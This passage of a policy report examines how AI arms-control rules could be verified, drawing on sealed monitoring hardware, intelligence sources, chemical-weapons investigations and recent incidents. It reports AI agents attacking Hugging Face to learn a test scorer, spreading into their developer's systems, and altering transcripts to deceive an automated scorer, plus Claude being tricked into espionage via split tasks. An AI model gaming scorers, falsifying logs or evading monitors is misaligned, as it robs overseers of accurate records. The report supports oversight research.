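For military computers that have to stay hidden, Harack and colleagues suggest sealing a small data center inside a shipping container:

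1. Both states inspect the chips and monitoring devices in a shared facility, then seal the container.
2. The owner moves it wherever it likes.
3. The devices keep reporting, through the owner's own network, that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that the chips are following agreed rules.
4. If the reports stop for longer than an agreed time, the owner has to bring the container back for another inspection.

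The verifier would then know what the computers were doing without knowing where they were. But Harack and colleagues point out that the verifier might find the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and noting exactly when the sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. Broken chips are another problem because repairing one would mean opening the container in front of inspectors or bringing it back to the shared facility.

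The states could make the task easier by restricting the containers to running finished models and keeping all major training in larger data centers at known locations. Harack and colleagues still call the whole proposal highly speculative, and they aren't sure a military would accept detailed records of its computing. But sealed devices are meant for states that don't trust each other, unlike most domestic remedies.

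Sealed devices would work better for some behavior bans than for others. They might show that a container ran only approved models, but not whether an agent had permission to enter a particular computer, because that depends on facts outside the container. The same commands could be a legitimate security test or an attack. The devices would also reveal nothing about computers the state had never declared.

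### People on the inside

Employees can recognize violations that no device was built to detect. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates on the investigation of those concerns. An engineer without safety duties who notices something wrong may not be covered. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

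These protections cover people who report to their employer or their own government. A rival could benefit if the concern became public, as happened when OpenAI employees told Reuters about the agents on the German wiki. But an employee who told a foreign government directly might be prosecuted as a spy, and one who revealed a classified program almost certainly would be.

Baker and colleagues nevertheless include whistleblowing among their methods for checking a rival. They mean narrow, private reports of treaty violations, with protection for whistleblowers from their own states. Each party would have to make it legal for its citizens to report to a treaty body. States could agree to this, but a state that was cheating would itself be responsible for keeping its promise to let citizens report. Whistleblower protection is therefore mainly a domestic remedy, though a treaty channel might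 occasionally expose something that nothing else could.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. The closest precedent Kwon and Casper give is nuclear power, where US government inspectors work inside the plants and can see monitoring data as it arrives. An evaluator who stayed in a laboratory for months would learn what normal operations looked like, which incident reports cannot show. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator with access to the instructions could also have seen that the GitHub submission was a violation.

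Within a single country, outside evaluation may be the most useful remedy for internal deployment, provided that evaluators can see every internal model and publish their findings without the company's approval. A voluntary pledge guarantees neither. The company can end the arrangement, and evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

Embedded evaluators would be much less convincing to a rival. China would have no particular reason to believe Americans invited by an American company, and the United States would be just as suspicious of evaluators inside a Chinese laboratory. To persuade a rival, the evaluators would have to come from the rival or a neutral body and report to someone outside the host country. Companies would then worry about trade secrets, and governments about espionage. The two companies' pledges also apply only to the companies themselves,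 so they don't place evaluators inside a military or intelligence agency that has bought a model and moved it onto a classified network.

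## Use prohibitions: intelligence on who does what with AI

Whether someone has breached a use prohibition depends on who they are, their purpose and the context. The use clause in the grid example is breached only when a state uses AI to attack a grid whose owner has not agreed to a test. An inspector could not establish any of this by examining the model, because a power company's security testers and a military hacking unit could download the same weights and type the same instructions.

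A verifier therefore needs evidence about the people and equipment around the model:

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account records of the provider, the company that runs the model for its users | Instructions, timing, targets and clues to the user's identity | They exist only if the user goes through a company's service |
| Intercepted communications | Orders, and so the purpose and the chain of command | States encrypt their orders, and a state that learns of an interception can end it |
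| Defectors and other insiders | Intentions, and whether staff follow the written rules | They are rare, may know only their own unit and may have motives of their own |
| Captured equipment | The hardware, and perhaps the software on it | A verifier can seldom get any before fighting starts |
| Forensic traces on a victim's computers | The methods and route of an intrusion | They may not show who gave the order or whether AI was involved |
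| Observed effects | The damage, and often the hostile purpose | They come late and can look the same without AI |

A verifier usually has to combine several of these sources. Account records may contain every instruction given to an AI system but list only a front company as the account holder, while an intercepted order may identify the military unit but not the AI tools it uses.

### A ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons

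Suppose two nuclear powers agree that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon, a principle that the American and Chinese leaders endorsed in 2024. Whether a state complies depends on what happens inside its command posts, where it could use AI in at least three ways:

1. The software sends the launch order by itself.
2. The software recommends a launch, and an officer has to approve it.
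3. The software sorts the warning data, and an officer decides on the basis of what appears on the screen.

The first plainly breaches the ban. The second breaches it if the officer approves whatever the software recommends. The third is harder to classify, because the officer decides freely but may know nothing about the supposed attack except what the software has selected.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the US and Chinese governments to define "meaningful human control" together, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Otherwise, both could use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. In the same article, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems.

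A rival's intelligence services could study four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What a rival could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The official rule on who may order a launch | Secret exceptions, and whether crews follow the rule |
| Exercises | How soon orders follow a warning, and who sends them | Whether the officer weighed the warning |
| Procurement | Purchases of software that links warning sensors to launch controls | What the finished software may do without approval |
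| Personnel | How many officers hold launch posts, and how they train | Whether their approval ever changes the outcome |

This evidence is better at exposing a breach than at confirming compliance. If launch orders in repeated exercises went out two seconds after each warning, no officer could have considered the warnings. But slow orders would not show that an officer had considered the warning, because a programmer can make the software wait five minutes. A state that abolished its launch officers would look guilty, but a cheating state could easily keep them in their posts.

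Even a complete record of approvals would be hard to interpret. Suppose an officer approves all 100 of the software's recommendations in a year of exercises, and each recommendation has a 1% chance of being wrong. An officer who caught every mistake would still have a 37% chance of approving all 100, because there might be no mistakes to catch. If a rival had thought the officer's review was equally likely to be real or a formality, it would now put the chance of a formality at 73%, which is reason for suspicion but hardly enough for an accusation.

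The state's own planners could learn more by secretly inserting false warnings and counting how many the officer rejects. A rival can't run that test, and a state that wanted to look compliant could script some rejections for its rival to intercept. Exercises also don't reproduce the pressure of a real alert. An officer with a few minutes to decide and no other source of information might approve a recommendation they would question in training.

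### The same missile with different software

Inspecting a missile would not show whether it accepts launch orders only from an officer or also from a computer, unless the owner let the inspector read its software. Two missiles that differ in this way could have the same body, engine and chips, so they would look identical in a satellite photograph and on an inspector's bench.

Even then, the owner could install different software after the inspector left. Harack and colleagues, citing arms-control work by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth among others, call this the software update problem. They consider several ways in which a state could show that an AI-enabled weapon complies with a rule:

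- **Limit what the AI controls.** A neutral inspector examines the design to confirm that the onboard computer can't fire the weapon. The owner could get around this by having a remote computer send the firing signal, but the weapon would then depend on a communications link that an enemy might jam.
- **Limit the hardware.** The owner shows that the weapon has too little computing power, memory or electricity to operate autonomously.
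- **Check the installed model.** Both sides watch the owner load an approved model, and inspectors later check that its cryptographic fingerprint hasn't changed. Harack and colleagues know of no existing equipment that could do this, and think it might take several years to develop. A version that permanently tied each weapon to one model would also prevent software updates.
- **Check the record of use.** The weapon logs what it does, and neutral analysts examine the log later, possibly after the war. Marc Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme of this kind in 2013. The owner could send cryptographic commitments to the logs in daily or weekly bundles, which would make it hard to rewrite them without revealing how many weapons it had in operation.

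The main obstacle to the first two is that an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to plan countermeasures. Human analysts who read the logs would also learn about the owner's operations and personnel.

A verifier could inspect captured wreckage without the owner's consent. But the owner has a good reason to build weapons that destroy the key to their software when damaged, since an enemy could otherwise copy the model. Harack and colleagues' ideal device would leave a readable fingerprint in the wreckage while keeping the model secret.

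These methods are even less useful for the nuclear ban. The decision to launch may come from a command center far from the missile, so inspecting the missile might not reveal that AI was making the decision. Reviewing the logs after a nuclear war would be too late.

A mechanical switch with no electronic bypass would be more useful. If inspectors could confirm that somebody had to turn it by hand, they would know that software alone could not launch the missile. The switch would protect against a malfunction, but it would not show whether the person turning it had any real choice.

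A state might also fear that foreign equipment near its launch controls could disable them. Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem when the United States considered sharing nuclear control technology to help secure Pakistan's arsenal. Pakistan's government worried that the technology might let Washington stop it from using its weapons, and nobody could resolve that doubt.

### An espionage campaign seen through a provider

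A verifier can learn much more when the user relies on a company's service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and identifies it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

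Anthropic's records covered most of the operation. Human operators chose the targets, and Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code and sorted stolen data. At its busiest, Claude carried out several actions per second. Anthropic estimated from the pace and pattern of activity that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

The records also showed when people intervened. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and choosing what to steal.

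Anthropic could tell that a person had approved the attack, but not how carefully that person had considered it. Two minutes could be enough time for an expert to assess a clear report, or for a bored operator to skim one. A rival watching a nuclear command post would have less detailed information than Anthropic did.

The purpose was also hard to recognize at first. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses, and they divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic detected the campaign only because the activity continued long enough to reveal a pattern, so a verifier who sampled a few exchanges at random might have mistaken them for an ordinary security test.

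Outsiders could confirm much less. Anthropic's report doesn't name the victims, provide technical indicators such as the attackers' internet addresses, or explain how the company connected the group to the Chinese state. The organizations that Anthropic warned could look for intrusions in their own networks, but the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that many other hackers use. A victim might suspect automation from the speed of the attack, but an ordinary script can also work quickly.

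The public therefore had to trust Anthropic about the AI's role and the link to China. The company had some reason to be candid, since it was admitting that spies had misused its product. But it also had a commercial interest in the report's argument that defenders need models like Claude.

If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own computers, even Anthropic would have seen nothing:

| Fact | What Anthropic's records provided | Where the evidence would be if the group hosted its own model |
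|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets | The operators' instructions | The group's logs, or reports from victims that noticed |
| AI's share of the work | An estimate of 80–90% | The group's logs |
| Human approval | The decisions and how long they took | The group's logs |
| Intrusions | A handful of confirmed cases | The victims' networks |
| Link to a state | Anthropic's judgment, on grounds it did not publish | Interception, insiders or forensic traces |

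The group had connected Claude to its hacking tools through an open standard, so it could probably have switched to another model, although a weaker one might have done worse. No provider would then have closed the group's accounts or warned its victims. A verifier might still have discovered the espionage but would have struggled to show that AI was involved, as a ban on AI espionage would require.

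AI providers still find misuse in their records. Malpedia, an online catalog of malware and reports about it, lists 37 group labels for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. But these records can only include groups that used Anthropic's models. A state has a strong reason to risk using a rival's service when it is much better than anything the state can run privately. By July 2026 open-weight models were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so this reason was weaker than a year earlier.

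Access to evidence is also unequal. American companies can watch Chinese hackers who use American models, but the Chinese government can't expect to get similar records of an American operation that uses the same models.

### The cost of proving a charge

A government that knows who did something, and why, still has to decide how much of its evidence to publish. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI faced this choice in September 2026, when they accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models.

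NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies allege that these companies have sent American models millions of requests since at least late 2024 and trained their own models on the answers, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

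No AI treaty prohibited this, but the charge requires proof of the same elements as a breach of a use ban. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate. They objected to who had used it, for what purpose and without whose permission.

China's commerce ministry called US accusations of AI theft "groundless" (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*). It also described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

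Providers had already published some evidence against the companies. In February, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports that Anthropic linked accounts to particular companies through internet addresses and other data. But a provider's records are unlikely to show what Chinese officials knew.

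Publishing more evidence can help copiers avoid detection. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the signs the agencies told companies to look for, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. American companies can use this list to find copiers, but copiers who read it can add pauses to their activity. The agencies also advised providers to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers without telling them, which works only while the copiers don't know they've been noticed.

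Evidence about the Chinese government could be much more sensitive. Publishing evidence from an intercepted message could lead Beijing to change how its officials communicate, and publishing evidence from an official who talked could endanger that person. The United States might then lose a source it also needs to detect preparations for war.

Withholding evidence makes a charge easy to deny, as Washington found in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He gave no source or technical basis, according to @IT's *AIにもサプライチェーン管理が必要？* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers soon pointed to the lack of evidence.

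Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said officials were finding "watermarks" from American models in Chinese ones. Dir.bg reports that the Treasury did not explain what these were. An explanation might have helped Chinese companies remove the marks, but without one, independent researchers could not look for them.

Researchers could still test Kimi K3 itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This would be expected if Moonshot had trained the model on Claude's answers, but it could also have learned the name from Claude's answers on public websites.

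Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, noted that Fable had been publicly available only since July 1, about two weeks before Kimi K3 appeared. He thought this was too little time for distillation alone to have produced such a strong model. His argument is persuasive against the claim that Moonshot simply copied Fable, but it doesn't rule out some copying, especially from older models.

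AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* notes that the September advisory contained more detail than earlier American accusations. That detail also gives critics more to check. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. They included GPT-5 among the copied models, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but a skeptic could reasonably ask what else in the document was imprecise.

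Other governments also have to consider Washington's motives. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) notes that Washington made the September accusation shortly before a planned visit by Xi Jinping, and a similar one in April before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing.

Suppose a neutral government initially thinks the charge has a 50% chance of being true. It believes that Washington would make the charge 90% of the time if it were true and 45% if it were false. The accusation then raises its estimate to 67%. If Washington also published evidence that it could produce in 90% of true cases but only 5% of false ones, the estimate would rise to 97%. If Washington withheld that evidence to protect its sources, the estimate would stay at 67%.

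Washington could show the evidence privately to a few allies, or wait to publish it until the source was no longer useful. The allies might be convinced, but other governments would still have only Washington's word. Waiting could make the evidence safer to publish, but would be a poor choice if the violation was still going on.

### Uses with and without visible effects

How much detecting a banned use depends on secret sources is partly a matter of how the use affects people outside the state that carries it out. If a state attacks a foreign power grid, the victim can investigate the blackout. A mass influence campaign has to reach its audience, so researchers can collect the posts and look for accounts that act together.

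Showing that AI wrote the posts is harder. Harack and colleagues note that even if providers kept a searchable record of everything their models produced, a user could edit the text enough to make it difficult to match. Researchers might therefore be able to prove that somebody ran a coordinated campaign, but not that it breached a ban on AI-run influence.

A state that uses AI to watch its own residents may harm no one abroad. The people under surveillance may never find out, and an arrest would not prove that AI was used, since the lead could have come from an informer. A rival would have to rely mostly on leaked documents, purchasing records and defectors. It might also hesitate to expose a valuable source to prove a violation that did not threaten its own security.

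AI that advises commanders can be just as hard to detect, even when the result is easy to see. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran as evidence of AI's growing military role, The Straits Times reports. Investigators can often identify the weapon used in an airstrike, but the crater would be the same whether an officer spent a day choosing the target or took the first name on a list compiled by software.

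## Investigating an alleged violation: the chemical weapons model

When the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models, other governments had little to rely on except the accusation and China's denial. An international team that collected its own evidence could have given them an independent account. Since the 1980s, states have had procedures for sending such teams to investigate alleged chemical attacks. The hardest test of those procedures came in Syria, where the accused government controlled much of the evidence.

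### How an investigation starts

The UN General Assembly created the oldest procedure, the Secretary-General's Mechanism, in 1987. Any UN member can report a suspected attack, and the Secretary-General can then send a team to establish the facts, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. The mechanism has no permanent investigators, so governments nominate experts and laboratories to a roster, and UNODA trains the experts between missions. Investigators used the current version in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, according to UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations*.

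Since 1997 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has handled allegations involving members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty gives members two procedures.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a vote of at least three quarters of its members within 12 hours of the request, so the accused would need 31 votes from other states to keep inspectors out.

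Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, inspectors are expected to leave within 24 hours of a request. They may enter affected areas, hospitals and refugee camps, interview witnesses and take samples, including control samples from neighboring ground. They must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning and a final one within 30 days. The report must include any impurities a laboratory finds that might show where a weapon came from.

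No member had requested either procedure by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments instead asked for improvised missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. The OPCW's staff can't start an investigation themselves, as its head reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), so even a strong right of inspection is of little use unless some government is willing to invoke it. After a chemical attack in 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection.

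In Syria, the OPCW split its investigations between two improvised bodies. The Fact-Finding Mission determined whether chemical weapons had been used, and the Investigation and Identification Team, which members authorized later, tried to identify who had used them.

### Ghouta: sarin established in 26 days

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area around Damascus. A UN team was already in the city to investigate earlier allegations. The United Nations (2013) published its report on September 16.

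The inspectors worked during daily five-hour ceasefires and spent a total of seven and a half hours in the affected suburbs. A sniper attacked their convoy on the first day. They still took 30 environmental samples, collected blood, urine and hair from 34 survivors, and interviewed more than 50 people.

Those samples would have meant little if Syria could have claimed that somebody had tampered with them. The team therefore kept a chain of custody, a record of who held each sample at every moment:

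1. Before going into the field, chemists sealed clean sampling wipes in vials and filmed themselves doing it.
2. Inspectors documented and sealed each sample in front of witnesses.
3. At least one inspector stayed with the samples until they reached the team's office.
4. On August 31 the team handed the sealed samples to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport while Syrian representatives watched.
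5. Staff checked and broke the seals under the team's supervision, divided the samples, resealed the portions and sent them to outside laboratories.
6. Each transfer produced a receipt.

The outside laboratories were "designated", meaning they had passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. In its final report on Syria, the team thanked laboratories in Finland, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands (United Nations (2013)). Using several laboratories made it harder to blame the result on one lab's mistake or one government's bias.

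The team found "clear and convincing evidence" that the rockets contained sarin. It did not identify who had fired them, because its task was only to establish the facts of the alleged use.

### Khan Shaykhun and the end of the joint investigators

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the individuals, groups or governments responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It could investigate any incident in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found definite or probable use of a chemical weapon. According to UNODA, no earlier UN or OPCW investigation had the power to assign responsibility.

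On April 4, 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The Fact-Finding Mission confirmed the use of sarin at the end of June. On October 24, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the joint investigators' mandate. Two days later, the investigators held the Syrian government responsible for the attack. Russia vetoed further attempts to extend the mandate in November, and the mechanism closed.

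Other governments then moved the work to a body where no country has a veto. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The veto had shut down one group of investigators but only delayed the work of attributing attacks, which a new team took up in June 2019.

### Douma: 43 deaths and a missing crime scene

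Two cylinders of chlorine hit apartment buildings in Douma, Syria, on April 7, 2018. The Fact-Finding Mission's visit was not fully independent. Syrian officials were present when inspectors took environmental samples, and the officials said they had no authority to enter one locked apartment, according to the interim report by the OPCW (2018). Inspectors also received samples and interviewed witnesses in a neighboring country. Laboratory results in late May showed no nerve agent, so the investigation depended on evidence of chlorine, which has many ordinary uses. The mission issued its final report in March 2019.

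In a report published almost four years later, the identification team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders (OPCW, 2023). One of the cylinders killed 43 people whom the team could name. Syria never let the team visit the sites, so investigators worked from 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples and more than 19,000 files. Experts modeled how the gas had spread through the buildings and dropped similar cylinders to compare the damage. Investigators also followed up suggestions from Syria and other states that the scene had been staged, but found no concrete information to support them.

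"Reasonable grounds" means a sufficient and reliable body of information. This is the usual standard for international fact-finding, and it is lower than "clear and convincing evidence" or the proof a criminal court needs. The team had no authority to declare that Syria had violated the treaty. The OPCW's member states decide that, much as governments rather than inspectors make the final judgment in nuclear arms control.

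The cylinders disappeared. The OPCW had warned Syria not to move or tamper with them, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria blames Israel for destruction of evidence in Douma chemical attack* (2021). Syria moved them without telling the organization, then reported them destroyed and blamed an Israeli airstrike. Global Issues' *Work still remains on Syria chemical weapons destruction, Security Council hears* (2021) covers the UN briefing on the loss. The Fact-Finding Mission had already examined the cylinders, so losing them did less damage to the case.

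| Attack | Time until a finding of chemical use | Time until a finding of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | 26 days | The UN team had no mandate to make one |
| Ltamenah, March 30, 2017 | 7 months | 3 years |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | 3 months | 7 months |
| Douma, April 2018 | 11 months | 4 years and 9 months |

The table includes the sarin attack at Ltamenah because inspectors could not visit the town, and the OPCW (2017) gave priority to Khan Shaykhun. Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of access, but the one team that reached the site within days, with its experts already in the country, finished much sooner than the others.

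### What a change of government revealed

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 and declared a weapons program. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observers thought Syria had eliminated the program by 2016, under OPCW verification. The OPCW kept finding gaps in the declaration but could not resolve them while Bashar al-Assad was in power.

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. The OPCW (2025) sent experts in March, April and June, and Jusoor's *Russia Sabotages Chemical Weapons Inspections in Syria* (2025) counts four visits by September. Press reports that year put the number of suspected sites above 100, far more than Assad's government had declared. By July 2025 the OPCW was asking members for help transporting equipment for expected destruction work in Syria, which would be unnecessary if Assad's government had declared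 and destroyed its entire chemical weapons program.

Inspectors verified the destruction of what Syria declared, but for more than a decade they could not establish that the declaration was complete. An AI verifier limited to declared data centers would be in the same position.

### The same steps after an attack on a grid

Suppose the power fails in a city in South. The grid operator finds that somebody has been inside its control computers, and South accuses North of sending an AI agent.

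An investigation would have to start quickly, because engineers restoring power may restart or wipe the affected computers and erase the evidence. Chemical traces in a soil sample would last for weeks. The Convention's 24-hour target for sending a team would suit this case well, as would its rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

The team would need access to both South's grid and the computers in North that ran the agent. South would probably let inspectors in, although it might hide details of its defenses. North could refuse, as Syria did at Douma. The Ghouta team found nearly everything it needed among the victims. A team working only in South could similarly establish that an intrusion had occurred, but it would learn much less about what had carried it out.

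| Possible sample | What it might show | Who could have altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from the grid's computers | When the intruder entered and what it did | The intruder, or South |
| Malicious code left behind | How the attack worked | The intruder, by planting misleading clues, or South |
| Records held by internet and storage companies | Where commands came from and stolen data went | The companies, or anyone who broke into them |
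| The agent's instructions and transcript | Whether an AI system did it, and on whose orders | North, or the agent |
| Model weights | Whether the model could have carried out the attack | North, by supplying a different model |
| Chip records | What a data center was running at the time | North, unless monitoring equipment was already in place |

Digital evidence is in some ways easier to handle than soil. If investigators take a cryptographic fingerprint of a log when they collect it, they can detect any later change. They can also copy the log perfectly, so laboratories in North, South and a neutral country could each examine the whole sample, whereas the Ghouta team had to divide a limited amount of material.

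However, the fingerprint doesn't protect against changes made before collection. Faking the evidence from Ghouta would have required sarin, rockets and dozens of people with sarin in their blood, while South would need only somebody who understood the format to fake a log. North could just as easily delete its own logs and then deny that they had ever existed.

States could make forgery harder by preparing before an attack. Daily commitments to logs, which Harack and colleagues suggest for AI-enabled weapons, would stop North from rewriting the records of its declared computers after South complained. Investigators could also collect records from neighboring grid operators and foreign internet companies as the equivalent of control samples. South would then have to forge several independent sets of records consistently.

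**An acceptable laboratory.** The OPCW's proficiency tests are a reasonable model for choosing laboratories. An organizer could give candidates records from staged intrusions, some by people and some by AI agents, mixed with records of harmless activity. Laboratories that sorted the records correctly would qualify. To test weights from North without letting South copy them, investigators would need something like the jointly guarded data center described earlier, which does not exist yet. Another difficulty is that much of the expertise is in the United States and China, the two countries most likely to accuse each other.

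### Whether an AI agent leaves its own trace

Sarin breaks down into chemicals that a laboratory can recognize, and the Ghouta team found them in many of its samples. AI agents leave no comparable residue that reliably identifies them. A computer's log records the commands it received, but a human hacker, an ordinary script and an AI agent can all send the same commands.

The pattern of commands can still suggest that the attacker was an AI agent. An agent may work faster than a person and adapt more flexibly than a script, and Hugging Face recognized its attacker as an agent. Messages between agents, like those on the German wiki, are another clue. But a state planning an attack could keep such messages on its own servers, slow its agents down, or have human operators type some of the commands.

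This gap would help North under a ban that covers only AI. North could deny the intrusion or, if the evidence was too strong, claim that its human hackers were responsible. Negotiators could close that loophole by forbidding any unauthorized entry into a grid, by people or machines. Investigators would then no longer have to prove that an AI was responsible. But states would have to accept a limit on their ordinary cyber operations, which they may value more than a promise about AI.

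### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The closest existing example is METR and Redwood Research's assessment of the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist published a joint report on August 26. They took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

| | UN team at Ghouta, 2013 | METR and Redwood, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted the mandate | The UN Secretary-General | OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack |
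| Who collected the evidence | The inspectors | OpenAI |
| Who analyzed it | Laboratories in several countries | The three investigators, mostly through agents running an OpenAI model |
| Who could remove material from the report | Not the accused | OpenAI, if the material was not public |
| Time from attack to report | 26 days | 46 days |

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents had done, why, and whether they had concealed it. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had encouraged the misconduct. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response, the full extent of the damage, and whether the agents' behavior fitted a wider pattern. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that OpenAI limited the analysis to July 7 through July 13. That left out the agents'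 earlier use of message boards and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all, after gaps in the data became clear. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied another 1,196, some of them duplicates, for a total of about 1,300. The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

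To check that the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. METR concluded that the agents in the dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant board activity. This is a clever check because it tests each set of records against the other. If an operator had withheld the transcripts behind a tenth of the messages, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have included some of those messages. But an operator that also removed those agents' messages from the board would pass. The investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had done this, but a state under suspicion could do it deliberately.

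The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained such alterations. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". Investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler ones. An inspector handling an agent's logs therefore has to consider that the agent may have altered them, as well as the accuser or the accused.

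The investigators could not read all this material because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 of credit from OpenAI. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledged that the analysis agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and could have lied without anyone noticing. In a dispute between states, a neutral laboratory would need a model that both sides trusted, perhaps an open-weight one run on the laboratory's own computers.

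The findings are still useful. The investigators reconstructed how the attack developed and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than steal answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that the company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. OpenAI had reasons to help the investigators, since it wanted to understand the failure and had already admitted responsibility. North would have neither reason to help if it had ordered the attack on South's grid.

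METR had already urged AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent investigators, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One reader who commented on the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted to go further and give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, with a law to compel companies that refuse. Such a law would be a substantial improvement within the United States, but it would not give investigators the right to enter a data center in another country.

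### An international body to assign blame

Several people have proposed a permanent body for attributing cyberattacks. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an independent organization to investigate attacks by states and publish evidence of who was responsible. The same year, researchers at the RAND Corporation proposed a consortium of technical experts that would exclude governments to make its findings more credible.

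One objection is that governments hold much of the best evidence, including intercepted communications, and would not share it with foreigners. A consortium without governments would depend heavily on victims and security companies for evidence. The OPCW's experience only partly answers this objection. Its Douma team reached a detailed conclusion without entering the sites, but it drew on information from member states and took years.

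Governments may also prefer to decide when to make an accusation. A public finding could push them into a confrontation they want to avoid, or contradict an accusation they had already made. The accused state would have even less reason to cooperate, and its allies might try to shut the body down, as Russia did with the joint investigators in Syria.

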